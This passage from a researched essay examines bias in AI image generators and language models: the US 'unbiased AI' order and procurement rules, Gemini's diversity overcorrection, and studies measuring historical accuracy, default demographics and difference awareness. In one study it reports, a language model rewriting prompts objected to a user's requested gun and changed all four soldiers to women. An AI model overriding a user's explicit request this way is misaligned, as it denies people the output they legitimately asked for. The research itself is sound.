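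The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* bars models from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

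The order's description of DEI includes any "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which would cover images of a varied group of chefs as well as historically false images of soldiers. Yet the order applies only to models that generate language, although its leading example is a set of pictures. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, partly closes this gap by telling agencies to apply its documentation rules to image tools "where practicable".

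Vought's memo requires agencies to ask vendors of language models for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, including the system's hidden instructions and the results of bias tests that use paired prompts. Such tests could have settled the dispute over Gemini's refusals. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

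The order remains in force, but agencies have written it into contracts differently. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued a clause at the end of September 2026 that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, though the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that nobody knows what counts as ideological content. The Pentagon stayed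 closer to the original order. A memo of 20 October described compliance as mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### How researchers answered the order

Chowdhury told Oremus that freedom from ideological bias is "impossible to do in practice". In her example, the same balanced answer about gun control might seem liberal in Texas, conservative in New York and radical in Malaysia. This is a good argument against a neutrality rule but a weaker one against the demand for historical accuracy, because the race of most German soldiers in 1943 does not depend on where the user lives. In 2024 she had said that relying on historical accuracy might reinforce an "exclusionary status quo", but also that departing from it could be simply incorrect.

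In *AI Could Never Be 'Woke'* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio disputed the order's account of Gemini. He blamed poor testing and an overcorrection of biased data, and denied that DEI was the cause. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the order's definition of DEI covers the correction he describes. The substantive disagreement is over whether developers should make such corrections at all. The order treats changes to racial representation as the threat to accuracy and does not mention that an unaltered model can misrepresent people too.

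Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, conceded more in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (2025). She called Gemini's images a "real design failure" that had distorted the truth, and attributed the launch to Google's rush to market. Her objection was that a company can test and retrain a model that overcorrects, but a government that penalises the concept of bias makes such repairs harder. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (February 2026) adds that "political bias" and "truthfulness" are contestable standards, and therefore describes federal contracting under the order as a tool for disciplining developers whose models serve progressive goals.

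The text gives some protection against that. It lets vendors meet the demand for transparency by disclosing a model's instructions, and it tells officials to avoid being too prescriptive. Mackenzie Arnold, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Oremus that he disliked the order's title but found the text "pretty reasonable", as long as officials focus on disclosure and do not apply ideological pressure.

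Phan thought the pressure was already working. After an earlier Trump order revoked Biden-era AI safeguards in January 2025, she said companies appeared to have removed the protections that once made their pictures diverse. The evidence in Perez's *The death of inclusive AI?* was one picture the journalist got from ChatGPT, which showed a chief executive as a young white man. A single picture is no better evidence of what ChatGPT usually produces than the viral screenshots were for Gemini.

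## What experiments show about the fix and the bias behind it

Researchers have since run larger tests, scoring hundreds or thousands of pictures by fixed rules. These tests measure how diversity insertion affects historical scenes in systems comparable to Gemini, and who appears in pictures when the user doesn't mention race or gender. None includes the version of Gemini that drew the soldiers, because Google had already withdrawn it.

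### What diversity insertion costs

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured *demographic factuality*, or how closely the race and gender of people in a generated historical scene match the record. They compiled 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender, each naming an event and a group of people who took part in it. They used the language model GPT-4o to propose the cases and label them from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of their labels correct.

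The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw the people in each case, with and without a phrase calling for diversity. FairFace, a program that sorts faces into seven racial categories, then classified the results. Suppose the record shows only white people at an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. Two of the scores would work like this:

- **Involved-group accuracy** is the share of categories that the picture gets right, whether present or absent. White people are correctly present and four other groups are correctly absent, so the score is 5/7, or 71%.
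- **Excess diversity** is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by seven. Here it is (3 − 1)/7 = 2/7, or 29%.

The accuracy score is lenient. A picture of the same event showing only Black people would also get 5/7 and have zero excess diversity, although everyone in it would be the wrong race. Wan and colleagues therefore also scored the most common group in each picture.

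The table gives DALL·E 3's scores on the racial cases, in per cent. Ranges cover the two diversity phrases that the researchers tried.

| Prompt | Involved-group accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9 | 19.0 |
| Diversity phrase | 56.4–56.6 | 28.4–31.0 |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9–64.8 | 21.1–23.5 |
| Diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5 | 14.4–15.0 |

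The diversity phrases lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by a little over eight percentage points and Stable Diffusion's by three to five. The paper's headline figure, an 11% fall, seems to be proportional and to include the gender cases as well. The gender scores are less trustworthy because the paper prints identical figures for both image generators on one of the phrases, which looks like a copying error.

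DALL·E 3's score of 64.9% before anyone added a phrase is more surprising. OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts may explain part of it, but Stable Diffusion, an open model the researchers ran themselves, scored only 63.7%. Some of the error may also come from FairFace, since one misclassified face can add a group that isn't in the picture.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, also found that image generators can misrepresent historical populations without any diversity insertion. They made 30,000 images with three open generators, using prompts for everyday activities in periods from the 17th century to the 21st. White people were generally over-represented, though scenes of farming and religion sometimes had more non-white people than expected. These comparisons are rough, because the prompts named no country and the baseline was GPT-4o's estimate of who would plausibly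 have been there.

Their evidence about objects is stronger. Software flagged anachronisms in a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and a quarter of its pictures of the 1930s, and its judgements matched human reviewers' 75% of the time. One generated 18th-century scene included headphones. These results support Luccioni's point that image models have no notion of time. Switching off diversity insertion would therefore not be enough to make historical pictures reliable.

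### Whether context restores accuracy

To correct the errors, Wan and colleagues had a language model read Wikipedia passages about who took part in an event and add those facts to the image prompt. Accuracy then rose above its original level, even with the diversity phrase still in the prompt. Asking the language model to reason step by step helped less. Even after it had established that only men took part, the diversity instruction could still lead it to plan a picture with both men and women.

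The test somewhat favours this remedy because the researchers used the same Wikipedia search to label the cases. An accuracy of 69% is not good, especially with such lenient scoring. Both image generators are now old, so the scores are best treated as historical, though the comparison between methods is more likely to still apply.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested context more directly. They chose 60 subjects, of which 20 leave race and gender open (a farmer), 20 fix the gender (a pope) and 20 fix the race (a Maasai person). They penalised a generator both for showing too little variety and for adding variety where it did not belong. Steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards random races and genders made its pictures more varied, but also altered subjects that should have stayed fixed. Results improved on both counts when a language model first judged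 which attributes the prompt left open, and were best when it rewrote the prompt. Sixty subjects is a small sample, but the finding fits Raghavan's account of what Google's tuning had missed.

In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had four language models turn each user prompt into several more varied ones. For prompts about jobs, the share of non-white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%. The gender balance the language models asked for varied by job, with most requesting equal numbers of male and female doctors but at most one woman among four soldiers.

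Peinl also included five historical prompts like those that had embarrassed Google, and the language models handled most of them correctly. However, Mistral's prompts called for women as three of four kings of England. ChatGPT's prompt called for a female pope, but Stable Diffusion drew a Black pope instead. Using a language model to account for context seems to make such errors occasional rather than systematic, but a product with millions of users would still produce many wrong images that critics could post.

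Long, specific prompts gave worse results. When the prompt was for a soldier with a gun, the language models produced objections to the gun, and Mistral changed all four soldiers to women. The user had already said what they wanted, and Peinl suggests instructing the language model to leave such prompts unchanged.

Judging context also takes time. On the university's hardware, rewriting a prompt took about 20 seconds, while drawing four pictures took 14. Peinl expects smaller models to cut the delay, but it still gives companies a reason to prefer a cruder method, like the one OpenAI used with DALL·E 3.

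### A fix that depends on the wording

Diversity insertion can also fail to happen. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Baum and Villasenor (2024) looked at the longer prompts that DALL·E 3 generated from short ones in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the longer prompt described a "diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. The longer prompt for just "rich people" did not mention diversity, and the pictures generally lacked it.

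They then asked 20 times for "a successful person". All 20 pictures showed what looked like a young white man in Western business dress. The longer prompts added details such as a tailored suit and a city office, but nothing about race, gender or age. The rewriting therefore introduced a stereotype about what success looks like, and the image model added the stereotypes about race, gender and age.

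The tests were small and covered one product over two months, but they clearly show that the image model still had its old defaults after the post-hoc fix, and that these reappeared whenever a prompt's wording failed to trigger the fix. This is what Phan meant by calling such fixes brittle. The results also give some support to Mitchell's preference for better training data, although Baum and Villasenor did not test whether better data would have helped.

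The word "diverse" may be part of the problem, because it can describe a group but not one person. Peinl noticed that a smaller language model kept using the phrase "diverse representation" even for pictures of a single person. To vary such portraits, a system has to choose a specific description each time, as OpenAI's 2022 fix for DALL·E 2 did.

### Who appears by default

Friedrich and colleagues also tested Imagen 3, Google's replacement for Imagen 2. The model rarely added variety where it did not belong, but showed too little where the subject was open. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 also showed too little variety in those cases. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety, but also added it inappropriately most often.

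The problem persists in newer models. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four *neutral prompts*, which name no race, gender or setting: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times per model, which gave 3,200 images, and used software to classify the faces.

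| Classified as | Google's model (1,600 images) | OpenAI's model (1,600 images) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women (any race) | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Overall, the software classified 96.4% of the people as white. A general bias against drawing white people would not produce these results, whatever Gemini did in 2024. The gender defaults were opposite, and OpenAI's depended heavily on wording. "A human being" produced 99% men, but "someone" produced 73% women.

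The race labels need some caution, because many of the people labelled white were not especially pale. Balestri separately measured skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of the images from Google's model fell into the third and fourth types. Balestri suggests that make-up and warm lighting explain part of this. The software may also have labelled some ambiguous faces white. But the near-absence of dark skin does not depend on the race labels, since only about 2% of the Google images across all four prompts fell into the two darkest types.

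A neutral prompt such as "a person" has no obvious correct answer, because the person could be anyone in the world. In November, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more concrete in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* by using 150 prompts naming an occupation, a place or a surname for which the US census reports racial composition. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

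Imagen over-represented white people by 20% in the occupational prompts. It under-represented Black people in every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Its images of "a person from Baltimore" showed far too many white people. The classifier labelled the person as Black in only 172 of Imagen's images.

The results were mixed. All three models came fairly close to the census for software developers, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced too few images of white people overall. Its images also differed most from the census. On average, about 45% of them would have had to change racial category to match it, compared with 31% for Imagen.

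Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, classified the images. Mucher and colleagues compared its labels with those of two human raters on a sample of 300 images. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.79 between the two raters and averaged 0.72 between the raters and Gemini. For the Hispanic label, kappa among all three was only 0.46, and Gemini often used that label where the raters saw someone white. If the raters were right, the study undercounts the white people in the models' images.

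The people in generated images are invented and have no race, so an automatic classifier records only how their faces look. The averages also do not describe ordinary use, because Mucher and colleagues tested cheap, fast versions of the models and deliberately chose jobs, places and names associated with each racial group.

Neither audit explains why the defaults look as they do. Balestri speculates that Google's model may draw so many women because the company overcorrected an earlier bias towards men, but did not test this. The audits also don't show that Google reversed its 2024 fix. Both examined newer models at a single point in time, and Balestri used Google's programming interface, which may treat prompts differently from the Gemini app. To detect a reversal, researchers would need to run the same prompts through the same product before and after it.

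### When fairness requires a distinction

Mucher and colleagues decline to say what an unbiased generator would draw. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and the researchers ask whether pictures of lawyers should reflect that share or show a more equal profession, a question that census data can't answer.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate such questions from factual ones. They begin with Gemini's images of soldiers, which they see as a symptom of treating every distinction between groups as unfair. They use *difference awareness* to mean a model's ability to treat groups differently, which fairness sometimes requires. For instance, a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Jews.

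Wang and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* questions, about how the world is, from *normative* ones, about how it should be. Who served in the German army in 1943 is a descriptive question. Whether to show a larger share of Black lawyers than the profession has is a normative one, and anyone who answers it should state the values behind the answer. When a user asks only for "a lawyer", it is unclear which kind of question they have in mind. For ambiguous requests, Wang and colleagues favour giving people several options, as Google Translate does when a Turkish sentence could mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor".

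*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) instead proposes an explicit demographic target. Before generating pictures of doctors, for example, the software looks up the profession's demographic make-up, records its sources and sets a target mix. Outsiders can then compare the target with the result. Somebody still has to choose whether the figures should describe a city, a country or the world. When the software finds no good statistics, it defaults to an even spread of skin tones, which could repeat Gemini's mistake for a poorly documented historical group.

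To measure difference awareness, Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions for language models, in eight sets. Four sets are descriptive and four normative. In each, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. The researchers used two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of correct answers among the questions that call for a distinction.
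- **Contextual awareness** takes those correct answers as a share of themselves plus all the answers that wrongly favoured one group when the two should have been treated alike.

If a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, but favours a group in 300 of the 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment, it scores 0.60 on the first measure and 0.67 (600/900) on the second.

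GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two conventional fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers also gave three of the larger models standard debiasing instructions, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions, but some factual answers changed too. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would say that neither sex was when told to be fair.

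The results show that a general instruction to be fair can make a model less accurate about groups. Prompts that instead encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness, but also led them to distinguish between groups when they should not have. Because the tests used text questions with fixed answers, they cannot show what happened inside Gemini.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the normative tests in October on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore had each model decide whether group membership mattered in the case before answering.

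One set of questions asks whether to make a special effort to bring more Black or white Americans into a given occupation. By the benchmark's standard, the answer should depend on whether the group is under-represented there. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 77% of the cases that called for a distinction. When the researchers questioned it again with two prompts that asked for an unbiased answer and one that only repeated the question, its average across the three fell to 25%. The two-step method raised accuracy to 90%.

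However, in the first step the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, when it was relevant in only half. Its accuracy over the whole set therefore fell from 60% to 52%. When the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, accuracy rose to 86%. The model was fairly good at acting on a distinction once it was told that one applied, but poor at identifying when one did.
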